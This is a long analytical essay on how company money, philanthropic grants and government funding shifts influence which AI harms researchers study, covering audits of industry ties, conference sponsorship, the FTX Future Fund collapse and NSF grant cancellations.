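Research on companies' own practices shows a similar pattern. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviewed 161 empirical papers on how people in industry deal with AI harms. Of these papers, 87% had at least one academic author, while only about 20% had an author from industry. Employees can observe these practices every day, but academics may be better trained to run interviews and more willing to publish what they hear.

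### Research that companies do not publish

Companies may study a harm without publishing the work, so a count of publications can make the harm look more neglected than it is. Delaney and colleagues write that companies may withhold safety research because it could help attackers, competitors or foreign governments, or because staff do not want to spend weeks writing a paper. This could be one reason the figure for misinformation is low, since the search terms included "spam" and "phishing". Google and Microsoft run large email services, and publishing the details of how they catch spam would help spammers.

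Companies that keep some of their research secret can also look more devoted to safety than they are. Suppose a company has 100 research projects, 10 of them on safety. If it publishes all 10 but only half of the others, safety makes up 18% of its papers but only 10% of its research. A commenter on Finke's post argued that this problem is serious, because the leading companies rarely publish work that improves their best models. For the same reason, the 16% of company papers that are on safety could overstate safety's share of the companies' research.

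Companies appear to be publishing less. Strauss and colleagues found that several institutions published fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023. Google DeepMind's output fell most, and they cite a report that DeepMind was holding back research for competitive reasons. Some universities also published less, so secrecy is probably not the only cause. If a company's internal review blocks papers that would embarrass it, then commercial interests are influencing which research is published.

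Companies' products offer some evidence of safety work that never becomes a paper. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 21 commercial AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as editing files or sending email. Fifteen ask the user for approval while they work, and 16 let the user limit what the agent can access. Academic research tended to focus on automatic methods that would replace the user's judgement. Five recent papers proposed one such method, but none of the 21 products used it. A comparison based on papers alone would miss much of what companies do to make agents safer.

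### What the staff believe

Researchers at AI companies may also choose alignment because they think it matters most. Delaney and colleagues note that concern about large-scale risks helped motivate the founding of all three companies they studied. Strauss and colleagues, who are more critical, describe the same concern as an ideology that spread from philosophers to companies and then to university centres. Under either account, we would expect a lot of alignment research even if it brings in no money.

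Differences between companies provide some evidence that commercial incentives alone don't determine what they publish. Anthropic wrote 12 of the interpretability papers in the 2022–24 sample, more than Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined. All three sell similar chatbots and face similar rules, so commercial incentives alone would not explain the gap. Delaney and colleagues suggest that it may reflect Anthropic's values and history. This is limited evidence, though, because it covers one company and one topic, and a single team with a good method could produce a dozen papers in that time.

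Commercial interest can also lead a company to act on its scientists' beliefs. Ahmed and Jia (2024), in *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, collected the AI principles of more than 8,700 firms and linked them to data on job advertisements, publications and patents. They argue that AI scientists strongly advocate responsible AI, and that firms commit to such principles to recruit these scientists. Their evidence covers published principles, not research topics, but companies could also fund research such as interpretability to attract scientists who believe in it.

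## Company money in universities and at conferences

Companies give professors grants, support their students and sponsor the conferences where they publish, so universities and companies are not fully separate. If this money affects what academics study, university papers are a poor guide to what researchers would do without companies, and comparing the two groups will make the gap between them look smaller than it should. Several teams have checked how common these ties are.

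### The Grey Hoodie Project

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), the best-known audit, covers the tenure-track research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Abdalla and Abdalla searched each professor's website and CV for grants or awards received at any point in the professor's career from any of 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Huawei and OpenAI. They recorded "unknown" if a professor had published too little information to judge.

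They counted professors as working on AI ethics if they had published at least one paper on the ethics or social impact of AI between January 2015 and April 2020. Of the 49 who had, 19 had received company funding, 14 had not, and 16 had unknown funding. The usually quoted figure, 58%, is 19 out of the 33 whose funding status was known. The share for all 49 could be anywhere from 39%, if none of the other 16 had company funding, to 71%, if all of them did.

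A wider measure also counts company money for a professor's doctorate or postdoctoral work, and any past job at one of the companies, including consulting and internships. By this measure, 32 of the 33 professors had a tie to at least one of the companies.

| Professors | Total | Company grant or award, where known | Any financial tie, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
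| AI | 135 | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| AI ethics | 49 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

AI professors in general are just as likely as ethics researchers to have a company grant, so these figures don't suggest that companies single out ethics researchers for grants. Ethics researchers score higher on the wider measure, but the difference is only about three people.

The wider measure also counts a summer internship long ago the same as a large current grant. And because only one of the 33 professors has no tie by this measure, even if we knew which harms all of them studied, we would have only one example of what a professor without ties works on.

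Abdalla and Abdalla also looked at opinion and commentary pieces in *Nature* and *Science*. They searched for machine learning together with words such as "fairness", "bias" and "ethics", and found 17 pieces by academics or company researchers about AI's effects on society. Ten of them (59%) had at least one author with a past or current financial tie to one of the companies.

The share of papers with at least one author tied to a company depends heavily on how many authors each paper has. If one researcher in five has such a tie, and each paper has four authors picked at random, 59% of papers will have at least one author with a tie.

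Mohamed Abdalla discloses a past internship at Google and funding from the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI institute that gets about a third of its money from industry.

### The comparison with tobacco companies

The project's name refers to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry campaign to recruit friendly scientists. In 1954, after reports linked smoking to lung cancer, American tobacco companies ran an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers promising to cooperate with people who protect public health. They also set up a body to fund independent scientists. By 1986 it had provided more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers.

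Most of that money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, including basic research on cancer. The people who chose the projects, often lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. They favoured research into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies began paying for ethics research when public opinion turned against them, much as tobacco companies had funded research. Amazon, for example, co-sponsored a $20 million programme on fairness in AI with the US National Science Foundation. The comparison is most useful for showing how funding can change a field without corrupting any single study. Even if all 2,600 tobacco-funded papers had been accurate, the public would still have learned less about smoking than it could have from other research with the same funding.

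The comparison with the tobacco industry is weaker on intent. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* points out that researchers could examine the industry's methods only because millions of pages of its internal documents became public. Nobody has a similar archive for AI, and Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't prove technology companies are trying to influence academia. They list other differences too. Many people think technology companies have done more good than harm, it is harder to trace an injury to an algorithm than to a cigarette, and critics often need a company's permission to study its systems.

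Tobacco companies also steered money away from research on the harm their product caused. Technology companies, however, have paid for research on bias in AI, so the complaint against them has to be that they favour a version of the problem that engineers can solve.

Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that they chose the comparison partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes, because academics who read early drafts could not see how funding might sway research. Google has used similar reasoning against its own critics, questioning work by the Campaign for Accountability, a non-profit, because Oracle funded the group and stood to gain from hurting Google.

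### FAccT and its sponsors

Some FAccT members had already raised concerns about company money in a questionnaire. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) argue that the conference gives credibility to the companies it should be challenging. Their main example is a 2021 paper about Pymetrics, which sells software for screening job applicants.

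The software gives applicants tasks similar to IQ questions and predicts how closely each applicant resembles an employer's successful staff. Researchers at Northeastern University tested the software and found that it met the four-fifths rule, an American guideline under which each group's pass rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's. If half the men pass, for instance, at least 40% of the women must pass.

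Pymetrics paid for the audit and set its scope, and four of the paper's eight authors were its employees, including its chief executive. The company later advertised its product as "independently audited". The paper disclosed the arrangement, but the reviewers may not have known about it, because FAccT hides authors' names from reviewers and did not then require full funding disclosures during review.

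Young and colleagues doubt that the paper would have appeared if the software had failed. We can't check that, but the case shows how a company can narrow a question. The auditors tested the software against a standard that Pymetrics already used, and did not examine whether resembling current staff is a good reason to hire someone. But the agreement gave them access to source code that outsiders almost never see.

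Companies also help to run FAccT. Young and colleagues counted at least nine members of its steering committee who listed a technology company as their affiliation. Six of the conference's 11 sponsors in 2021 were companies, if OpenAI counts as one, and most of the others were foundations. Microsoft (2022) says it sponsored that year's conference and contributed to 17 accepted papers.

Young and colleagues partly blame these ties for FAccT's neglect of people harmed by algorithms. But sponsorship alone is a weak explanation, since NeurIPS also takes company money and publishes far less than FAccT on participation and accountability. Young and colleagues recommend a public register of research funding across computing and a much larger role for activists. Young had recently interned at Microsoft Research, and the three disclose that they know the founder of a company that competes with Pymetrics.

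### Who pays for conferences

FAccT's sponsors are typical of computer science conferences. The essay *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy lists the sponsors of 25 leading computer science conferences from 2019 to 2021. The ten organisations that sponsored the most conferences included Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but no government agencies or non-profits. The US National Science Foundation sponsored five of the 25, typically giving $15,000 to $25,000 each time.

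Conference sponsors receive benefits in return. A company that gave at least $50,000 to the 2021 CHI conference on human-computer interaction was entitled to 34 benefits. Top sponsors can receive private meeting rooms, advertising and lists of attendees interested in jobs.

The essay also states that 84% of computer science professors receive company funding. That number matches Abdalla and Abdalla's wider measure, which covers only four elite universities, leaves out professors whose ties are unknown and includes people who once had an internship. The figure therefore doesn't support a claim about all computer science professors.

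Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who has helped organise such conferences, replied in the comments that the essay gave no evidence of control. He wrote that registration fees cover the core costs of the conferences he knows, and that these conferences could survive without sponsors, who pay for extras such as student travel. He also suggested that academics may be influencing companies instead, because companies have hired so many professors that academics now set the companies' research agendas. Another commenter thought that sponsors mainly want to recruit, and that they spend far more on hiring researchers than on conferences.

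These replies make it less likely that a sponsor could dictate a conference's programme, but companies could still influence research through recruitment. A student who hopes for a job at Google has a reason to work on what Google needs.

### Company ties in machine learning and language research

Such ties extend beyond ethics research. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched 10,772 papers published from 2015 to 2019 at NeurIPS, ICML and the computer vision conference CVPR. Between 15% and 20% of the papers written only by academics named a company in their acknowledgements, and this share did not clearly rise or fall. Only three papers in the full set contained an explicit conflict-of-interest statement.

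Hagendorff and Meding also searched the papers for words such as "fairness", "privacy", "security" and "AI safety". The share of papers containing at least one of these words differed by only 3.1 percentage points between academia and industry. They conclude that academia has no ethical "superiority" over industry.

That result counts against the idea that company researchers ignore social issues, but it can't show whether company money changes what academics study, because money that pushed academics towards companies' priorities would also make the two groups look alike. A better test would compare academic papers that thank a company with those that don't. The word search is also crude, because it counts both a paper on network security and one on discrimination in lending.

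For *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) checked the author affiliations on 58,687 language research papers. Of these, 27.65% had at least one author who worked for a company, and in 2024 the share was more than a third. Only 2.7% of the papers were written entirely by company employees. Bosten and Kleinberg count every company affiliation as a conflict of interest, whether or not it affected the research.

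Researchers can also depend on companies without taking their money. For *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023), Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues randomly sampled 100 papers from the 2022 language conference EMNLP. Of these, 87 used a pre-trained model, which someone else had already trained on a large amount of text, and companies had produced nearly all such models. Only three of the 100 papers were about ethics.

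For each paper, the team recorded the works that mattered most to it, such as the models and datasets it used and the earlier results it tried to beat. Companies contributed to 13.3% of language research papers overall in 2022, and they contributed to the recorded works more than three times as often.

The factor of three depends on that low baseline. In the sample itself, 44% of papers had a company author, and Bosten and Kleinberg's figure for language research in 2022 is 36%. The excess over either figure is much smaller. Still, the finding that 87 papers relied on pre-trained models doesn't depend on any baseline. It means that a researcher with no company grant may be able to study only the harms that appear in the models companies release. Aitken and colleagues say their results are not proof of capture.

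### Whether researchers with ties choose different topics

The newest audit, unlike the others, compares topics. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had worked for or been funded by Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, or had written papers with those companies' staff, within the three to five years that the journals' disclosure rules cover.

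They found such ties for 49% of the papers, although only 21% of the authors had one. Only 20% of the papers contained any sign of a tie. Among the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had at least one. The 10% of authors with the most company contact accounted for 79% of the total, measured in years of funding or collaboration.

The team then sorted the papers into five groups by the works they cited. Papers with company ties were unusually common in the group on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in the group on platform dynamics, such as how a network's structure affects what spreads. In the other three groups, which included mental health, ties were about as common as in the whole collection.

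We'd expect this pattern if companies preferred research that attributes a problem to users' choices over research that attributes it to the product. Differences in academic training could also produce it. The misinformation papers often use experiments with false headlines, and the platform papers use network analysis, so the two groups may come from different disciplines, and companies may work more with one than the other.

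Many company ties probably remain hidden. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked journal editors' CVs and found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. If some authors counted as independent also had ties, the real difference in topics could be larger than the measured one.

Poor disclosure also occurs outside research on social media. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy (2025)* found that five of the 17 authors on an AI policy article, including a vice president of AI research at Meta, had company affiliations that the article didn't mention. Bak-Coleman and colleagues disclose their own company ties. Google and Meta paid for two of the four to stay at conferences, and those two belong to a research centre that has received money from Microsoft.

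### Design fixes and the case for company money

Some ethicists think companies influence even researchers who never take their money. They argue that companies release products that cause harm, and that academics then spend their time trying to fix it, usually by proposing better designs. Other funders then pay for this work too. In 2019, two Danish foundations announced 100 million kroner for research on democracy in a data-based society, which these critics see as money for fixing harms that companies caused.

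A design fix can leave unchanged how an AI system classifies people and what it is used for. When facial recognition worked badly for women with darker skin, IBM assembled a more varied collection of faces. The new collection still sorted people into two genders. Making the system more accurate also doesn't settle whether the police should use it. The critics want researchers to study who gains power from AI and who loses it, and to work with the people it harms.

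This argument fits the finding that most papers on bias offer a new method or benchmark. But engineers also prefer problems they can measure and solve, and probably would without help from companies. The argument is also hard to test, because it predicts design fixes from researchers with and without company money.

Defenders of company money point out that it also pays for criticism. At FAccT in 2020, Google's AI ethics team rented a flower shop for a fair where activist groups, including the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, presented their work. Young and colleagues call the fair the most successful example of activist perspectives at the conference, but add that it made Google look radical.

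In an essay in VentureBeat (2020), a writer who had accused technology companies of co-opting socially conscious computer scientists similarly conceded that the accusation overlooked those scientists' resistance from inside the companies. Such resistance has limits. In December 2020, Google forced out Timnit Gebru, the co-lead of its ethical AI team, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, according to MIT Technology Review (2020).

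Companies also enable some research that nobody else could. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research (2025)*, an earlier paper by Bak-Coleman and others, acknowledges that collaboration can give academics data they would otherwise never see. Dietterich agrees with the critics that universities should act as a counterweight on questions of power. He says a few companies have had the courage to fund such research, but academics must be ready to lose that money, so governments and foundations should provide steady support.

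### Why an audit of ties cannot separate selection from influence

Suppose ten of 20 fairness researchers have company grants. Eight of those ten write mainly about technical fixes, compared with four of the ten without grants. The gap could have arisen in two ways:

| Researchers who write mainly about technical fixes | Ten with grants | Ten without |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 8 | 4 |
| Before the grants, under selection | 8 | 4 |
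| Before the grants, under influence | 4 | 4 |

Companies may choose researchers who already work on technical fixes (selection), or their money may lead researchers to change topic (influence). An audit of researchers' current ties and topics can't distinguish between these explanations, because it would find the same result in both cases. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether company ties shift researchers' priorities or companies choose researchers who already share theirs. *The Grey Hoodie Project* provides even less evidence, because it didn't record which harms the ethics professors studied.

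Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company. The same comparison would work for company grants, using researchers without them to measure how much the whole field changed over the same period. If researchers without grants had also turned to technical fixes, the grants would explain less of the change.

Health research has a much longer history of such studies. Alice Fabbri and others at the University of Sydney (2018) reviewed 36 studies of how industry sponsorship affects research agendas in different fields. Nineteen compared the topics of research funded by different sponsors and showed that industry tends to favour products and activities it can sell. In ten, researchers described their experiences, and most knew sponsorship could affect which questions get studied.

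The other seven studies used companies' internal documents. These documents are the strongest evidence of deliberate influence, because they describe how companies set out to reshape whole fields by funding topics that supported their legal and political positions. The 19 comparisons of topics have the same weakness as the audits in AI, since they didn't track researchers before and after a grant.

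Comparisons of topics in health research have also had mixed results. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that in another study by Fabbri, 40% of the projects that food companies sponsored looked at lack of exercise and 10% at highly processed food. That looks like an attempt to shift the blame, but we would need the same percentages for projects with other funding to be sure. A 2017 analysis of long-term studies of diet and obesity found no significant difference in topics between industry-funded studies and the rest, although few of the studies disclosed food-industry money.

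Asking scientists has limits too. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that researchers may not notice outside influences on their own choices. It also warns that looking only at direct ties can miss company influence on researchers who have none. A before-and-after comparison of AI grant holders with other researchers would have the same problem. If the researchers without grants also adopted companies' priorities, because they used the same models or hoped for the same jobs, the change would look like a general trend and the comparison would underestimate the companies' influence.

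## Grant records and sudden changes in funding

Foundations and governments fund much of the research on AI harms that companies don't fund, and they usually publish the amount, recipient and date of each grant. The dates are the most useful part because they let readers check whether researchers changed topic after the money arrived or stopped.

### Who pays outside companies

The largest funder of AI safety outside companies is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently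 Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

Other donors with similar aims are much smaller. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, estimates that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, made 89 AI safety grants worth about $35 million in 2025. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed more than $60 million, and the Swiss non-profit Macroscopic gave about $30 million. Schmidt Sciences, a science foundation outside effective altruism, gave $10 million to 27 academic projects on AI safety. Many of the digest's numbers are guesses from public information. For example, its forecast that Longview will direct $350 million in 2026 is based on a $177 million rise in the total on Longview's website in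 the first half of the year.

The biggest recent pledge on the ethics side is probably the $500 million from Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes a five-year programme covering democracy, education, work, the arts and security. The members include Ford, Mellon, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, according to The NonProfit Times' *10 Funders, $500 Million Targeting AI and Humanity*. Two members, MacArthur and Omidyar, also funded some of the studies that examine which harms researchers neglect.

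The coalition's shared fund has only begun making grants. In May 2026 it awarded $8 million and set aside another $10 million for an open call, according to Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). The grants listed in Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* include $500,000 for the Pulitzer Center to help journalists report on AI and $500,000 for TechEquity to hold the technology industry accountable. Another $3 million supports AI Civics, a project led by Data & Society, where Silva's co-author Oduro works. Most of this money will never lead to a paper at NeurIPS or FAccT. Dividing each field's funding by its number of conference papers would therefore make ethics funding seem to achieve little, because much of it pays for other kinds of work.

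Governments fund both fields, often through programmes for AI in general. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* reports that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, compared with about $1 billion a year for computer science as a whole. In 2022, the UK's research funder put £117 million into training at least 500 doctoral students in AI, with "responsible and trustworthy AI" as one of several priority areas. The British government also paid £8.5 million for a programme on the ethics of AI, described in its *Government funding boost for life-changing technologies*. An academic who studies fairness or robustness may well be funded by a general computer science grant, which wouldn't appear in a tally of funding for either field.

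| Funder | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million committed | 2025 | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| Longview Philanthropy | More than $60 million directed | 2025 | AI safety, mostly with other donors' money |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $35 million | 2025 | AI safety, mainly existential risk |
| Humanity AI | $500 million pledged | Five years | AI's effects on democracy, work, education, the arts and security |
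| NSF safety programme | $20 million | 2023–24 | Academic research on safe machine learning |
| UK ethics programme | £8.5 million | Whole programme | Ethical problems of AI |

Adding these figures together would count some money twice, even if they covered the same years, because Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the NSF's $20 million. Recipients' announcements have the same problem. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the backers of one research group.

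Funding totals also differ in the purposes they cover. For 2024, the *Overview* counts $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy for AI safety, while Coefficient Giving's own figure is $168 million. The *Overview* used public grant records and included only research on risks from advanced AI, whereas Coefficient Giving also included fieldbuilding and security. Neither figure is wrong, but a graph that used the *Overview*'s figure for 2024 and Coefficient Giving's for 2025 would show spending rising more than fivefold when it only doubled.

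### Why a sudden change is a better test than a total

Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety slightly more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, and so did Silva and Oduro's count of safety papers. The 2025 grants are unlikely to explain much of the increase in papers, because authors had submitted most of the 2025 papers by the end of May, and a grant approved that year would rarely have produced a finished paper by then. If the two increases are connected, the growth in research could also have raised spending, since more safety researchers means more people asking for grants.

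A sudden change in funding is useful evidence when its cause is unrelated to what researchers want to study. Suppose the foundation that supports Ana, the hypothetical student who moved from lending software to deceptive models, loses all its money in a bank failure. The loss doesn't change her opinions about AI. If she keeps studying deception with whatever money she can find, that suggests selection. If she returns to lending software because a bank regulator is offering grants, her topic depended at least partly on the funder.

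As with company grants, the test also needs a comparison group, in this case similar researchers who kept their funding. The estimated effect is the change among researchers who lost funding minus the change among those who kept it, which economists call a difference in differences.

Suppose there are two groups of 50 researchers, and safety makes up 80% of the papers in each. One group's funder collapses. Two years later, safety accounts for 55% of that group's papers and 75% of the other's:

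effect = (55 − 80) − (75 − 80) = −20 percentage points

Without the second group, we would have attributed the whole 25-point fall to the funder's collapse. The calculation assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if the funder had not collapsed. Researchers can partly check this by seeing whether the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years.

The percentages can also be misleading when researchers leave the field. If ten researchers in the first group take jobs in banking, they publish nothing, and the share is calculated only from those who stayed. Those who stayed might be the most committed and have other grants to fall back on, so safety's share could even rise. Counting the safety papers each original group produces, including zeros for the people who left, is safer.

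### How much money it takes to change a scientist's topic

Nobody has made this calculation for AI ethics or safety, but there is a good study of medical research. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) examined how scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) offered money for topics it had chosen. Scientists could ignore these calls and propose their own ideas in the NIH's ordinary competitions, which were much larger. Myers used a text-matching program to score how similar each call was to each scientist's earlier papers, then looked at who applied.

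The data contain more than 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call, and the scientist applied in about one in 1,800 of them. Both the money and the topic affected who applied, but the topic mattered far more. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the results, *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

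A funder had to offer about four times as much expected money to get scientists to move one standard deviation further from their past work. An earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the increase as $1 million a year and calls the change of direction "qualitatively small". Myers gives the example of a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys and could next test a dengue vaccine in monkeys or work on a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. The second project is about one standard deviation further from the Zika work, so the team would need about four times as much expected funding for it to find the two equally attractive.

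Switching from research on lending software to research on deceptive models looks like at least as big a change as that. If AI researchers responded to grants as NIH applicants do, an ordinary grant would seldom lead an established fairness researcher to switch to existential risk, and most matches between funders and topics would come from selection rather than from researchers changing topics.

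However, it would probably take less money to get AI researchers to change topics. A single piece of equipment in a biology laboratory often costs more than $100,000, while someone who trains language models can study bias one month and deception the next on the same computers. NIH staff also told Myers that they use special calls to fill gaps in areas without active grants. Scientists may dislike those areas for other reasons, which would raise the estimated price of getting them to switch.

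The biggest difference is probably the researchers' age. Myers's method relies on a researcher's earlier papers, and a first-year doctoral student has few, if any. Students have little to give up when they choose a topic, and both fields have recruited heavily among them. A funder could change what a field studies by paying for new students, without getting any professor to change topics.

It's also unclear how long a change would last. *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (Dinerstein, 2019), a summary of Myers's draft, reports that many scientists went back to their main interests after the special grant ended. Myers's published paper is more positive about whether such grants are worth the money, because the scientists who pursue them appear to be more productive.

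The terms of a grant seem to matter less than its topic. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) surveyed a representative sample of American academics about hypothetical grants that varied at random in size and length. Longer grants made only tenured academics more willing to take risks, while larger grants and longer grants both reduced the pressure to work fast. A grant's design had small effects on how people said they would do their research, and made more difference to who would want the grant. This again suggests that grants select researchers more than they change them, although people may be bad at predicting how money would change them.

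### The rise and collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The closest event to Ana's bank failure was the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, in November 2022. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) reports that the FTX Future Fund had opened that February with money from the exchange and aimed to spend up to $1 billion in its first year. The fund wanted to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and AI was one of about a dozen areas it supported.

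*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million in the fund's first four months. Of these, 76 went to AI, totaling about $20 million, less than the fund spent on effective altruism ($34 million) or on biological risk and recovery from catastrophe ($30 million). By August, AI safety had received about $32 million, according to the *Overview*.

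*How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* gives a much higher figure, citing a New York Times report that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI organisations. But $500 million of this went to Anthropic, a company, so the total is a poor measure of grants to researchers.

The fund tried to bring in new people as well as support existing projects. It gave up to $490,000 for a nine-week summer course in machine learning and AI safety for up to 100 students. More than 20 university students received between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer research or study, mostly on AI safety. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, received $1.5 million for himself, his students and collaborators to work on the theory of alignment. Nearly all the students would be missing from a count of published papers for the first few years.

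Beckstead and colleagues also describe a grant that they thought had changed someone's career. One of the more than 100 people the fund had given their own budgets found a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by a law student, Braden Leach. The fund approved a grant within 24 hours, and Leach turned down a law firm to work on biosecurity policy. The case involves both selection and influence, because the fund picked Leach for what he had already written, but without the money he would apparently have stopped writing about the subject. The account comes from the fund, which had an interest in showing that its grants made a difference.

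FTX ran out of money in early November 2022. The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned on November 10, saying that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants, according to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022). FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Howcroft reported that some academics never received the money they were due, while others tried to return grants before a court could order them to. One Cambridge student dropped out after a grant fell through.

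FTX collapsed for reasons unrelated to the merits of AI safety, so its collapse could help test whether funding changes what researchers study, but nobody has published a measurement of that effect. Published paper counts can't be used to isolate it. In Silva and Oduro's data, safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, soon after the field lost one of its biggest new funders, so that fund's money was clearly not essential to the growth. But OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, and the release brought the field far more attention than FTX had. Any comparison of the field before and after November 2022 therefore combines the effects of both events.

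Comparing individual grantees would avoid this problem, since ChatGPT became available to all of them. Researchers could compare grantees who had received all their money by the summer with those still waiting for it in November. Whether a grantee was paid in July or promised a payment in December probably depended more on paperwork than on how much they cared about AI. The comparison would still be messy, because grantees paid after August 11 risked having to return the money.

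The fund's open call, which drew over 1,700 applications, offers another comparison. Reviewers judged about 20% of them worth fairly close consideration, and the fund supported 18% of those. The remaining applicants in that group, roughly 280, were rejected before anyone knew that FTX would fail. Only 15 of the 69 successful applications concerned AI, so if the share was similar among those rejected, the useful sample might be around 60 people.

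Other donors also replaced some of the lost funding. Open Philanthropy gave $753,162 to help individual grantees with their career plans, and listed its grants to affected organisations separately. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023) still estimated that funding for all effective altruist causes was several hundred million dollars a year lower than effective altruists had expected. If grantees who received replacement funding continued the same work, that would be weak evidence that the original money hadn't influenced them, because the new funder had similar priorities. Cases like the Cambridge student, who received no replacement funding, are more informative.

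### Cancelled grants at the US National Science Foundation

The second case mainly affects ethics research. On April 18, 2025, the NSF announced that it was ending grants that no longer matched its priorities, including those for research on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation. In the following weeks it cancelled well over 1,000 grants, in many fields besides AI, with education research losing the most.

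These cuts are a worse test than the FTX collapse because the government chose its targets by topic. A fairness researcher who lost a grant and an optimisation researcher who kept one already differed in what they studied, and the political pressure on fairness research continued after the grant ended. If the fairness researcher moved to a politically safer subject, we couldn't tell whether she did so because she was short of money or because she was afraid of losing the next grant.

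A court ruling created a better comparison. In June 2025, a federal judge in California ordered the NSF and two other agencies to restore grants they had cancelled at the University of California. Researchers there got their grants back, but researchers with similar cancelled projects at universities outside the case did not. Restoration depended on where researchers worked, and both groups had faced the same political signal. So far nobody has used this comparison to measure what happened to research on AI harms.

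The cuts also cannot explain why the share of ethics papers at mainstream conferences fell in 2025, since most of that year's papers were written before the cancellations began. Any effect on publications would start to appear in 2026.

Any effect of the cuts may be hard to recognise even then. A researcher who wants to keep a grant can remove the word "equity" from an abstract without changing the experiment. A count based on abstracts, like Silva and Oduro's, would then record a drop in ethics research when only the vocabulary had changed. Anyone studying the cuts would have to read whole papers, or at least check whether the papers still report results by race and gender.

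The NIH now issues far fewer of the targeted calls for research that Myers studied. According to Scientific American's *U.S. science is in chaos*, it used to publish as many as 850 notices a year seeking specific kinds of research, but issued 120 in 2025 and only 14 by mid-March of 2026. An agency that stops issuing these notices has less power to steer scientists towards problems it considers neglected.

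### New wording at the US and UK safety institutes

In early 2025, two governments changed what their AI safety institutes asked researchers to work on. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and worked with a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and non-profits. In March, it sent the members a revised cooperation agreement. Will Knight reported for WIRED that the institute had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted members to contribute, and had asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias" instead. In the earlier version, the institute had encouraged work on models that discriminate by race, gender, age or wealth. In June, the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

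The change did not cut funding, because under American law an agency can share staff, equipment and data through such an agreement but can't pay its partners. Any effect on research topics would have come through access or through what researchers inferred about the government's preferences. The change is therefore useful for studying the effect of a funder's stated preferences separately from the effect of its money. Researchers could test for this by comparing what members published before and after March 2025 with work by similar organisations outside the consortium. Nobody has done this, and the comparison could miss part of the effect because the outside organisations would have read the same news.

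The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025. It said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech and would give priority to serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. It also created a team with the Home Office to work on criminal misuse. When the government launched the institute in November 2023, it had promised that the institute would examine everything from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control.

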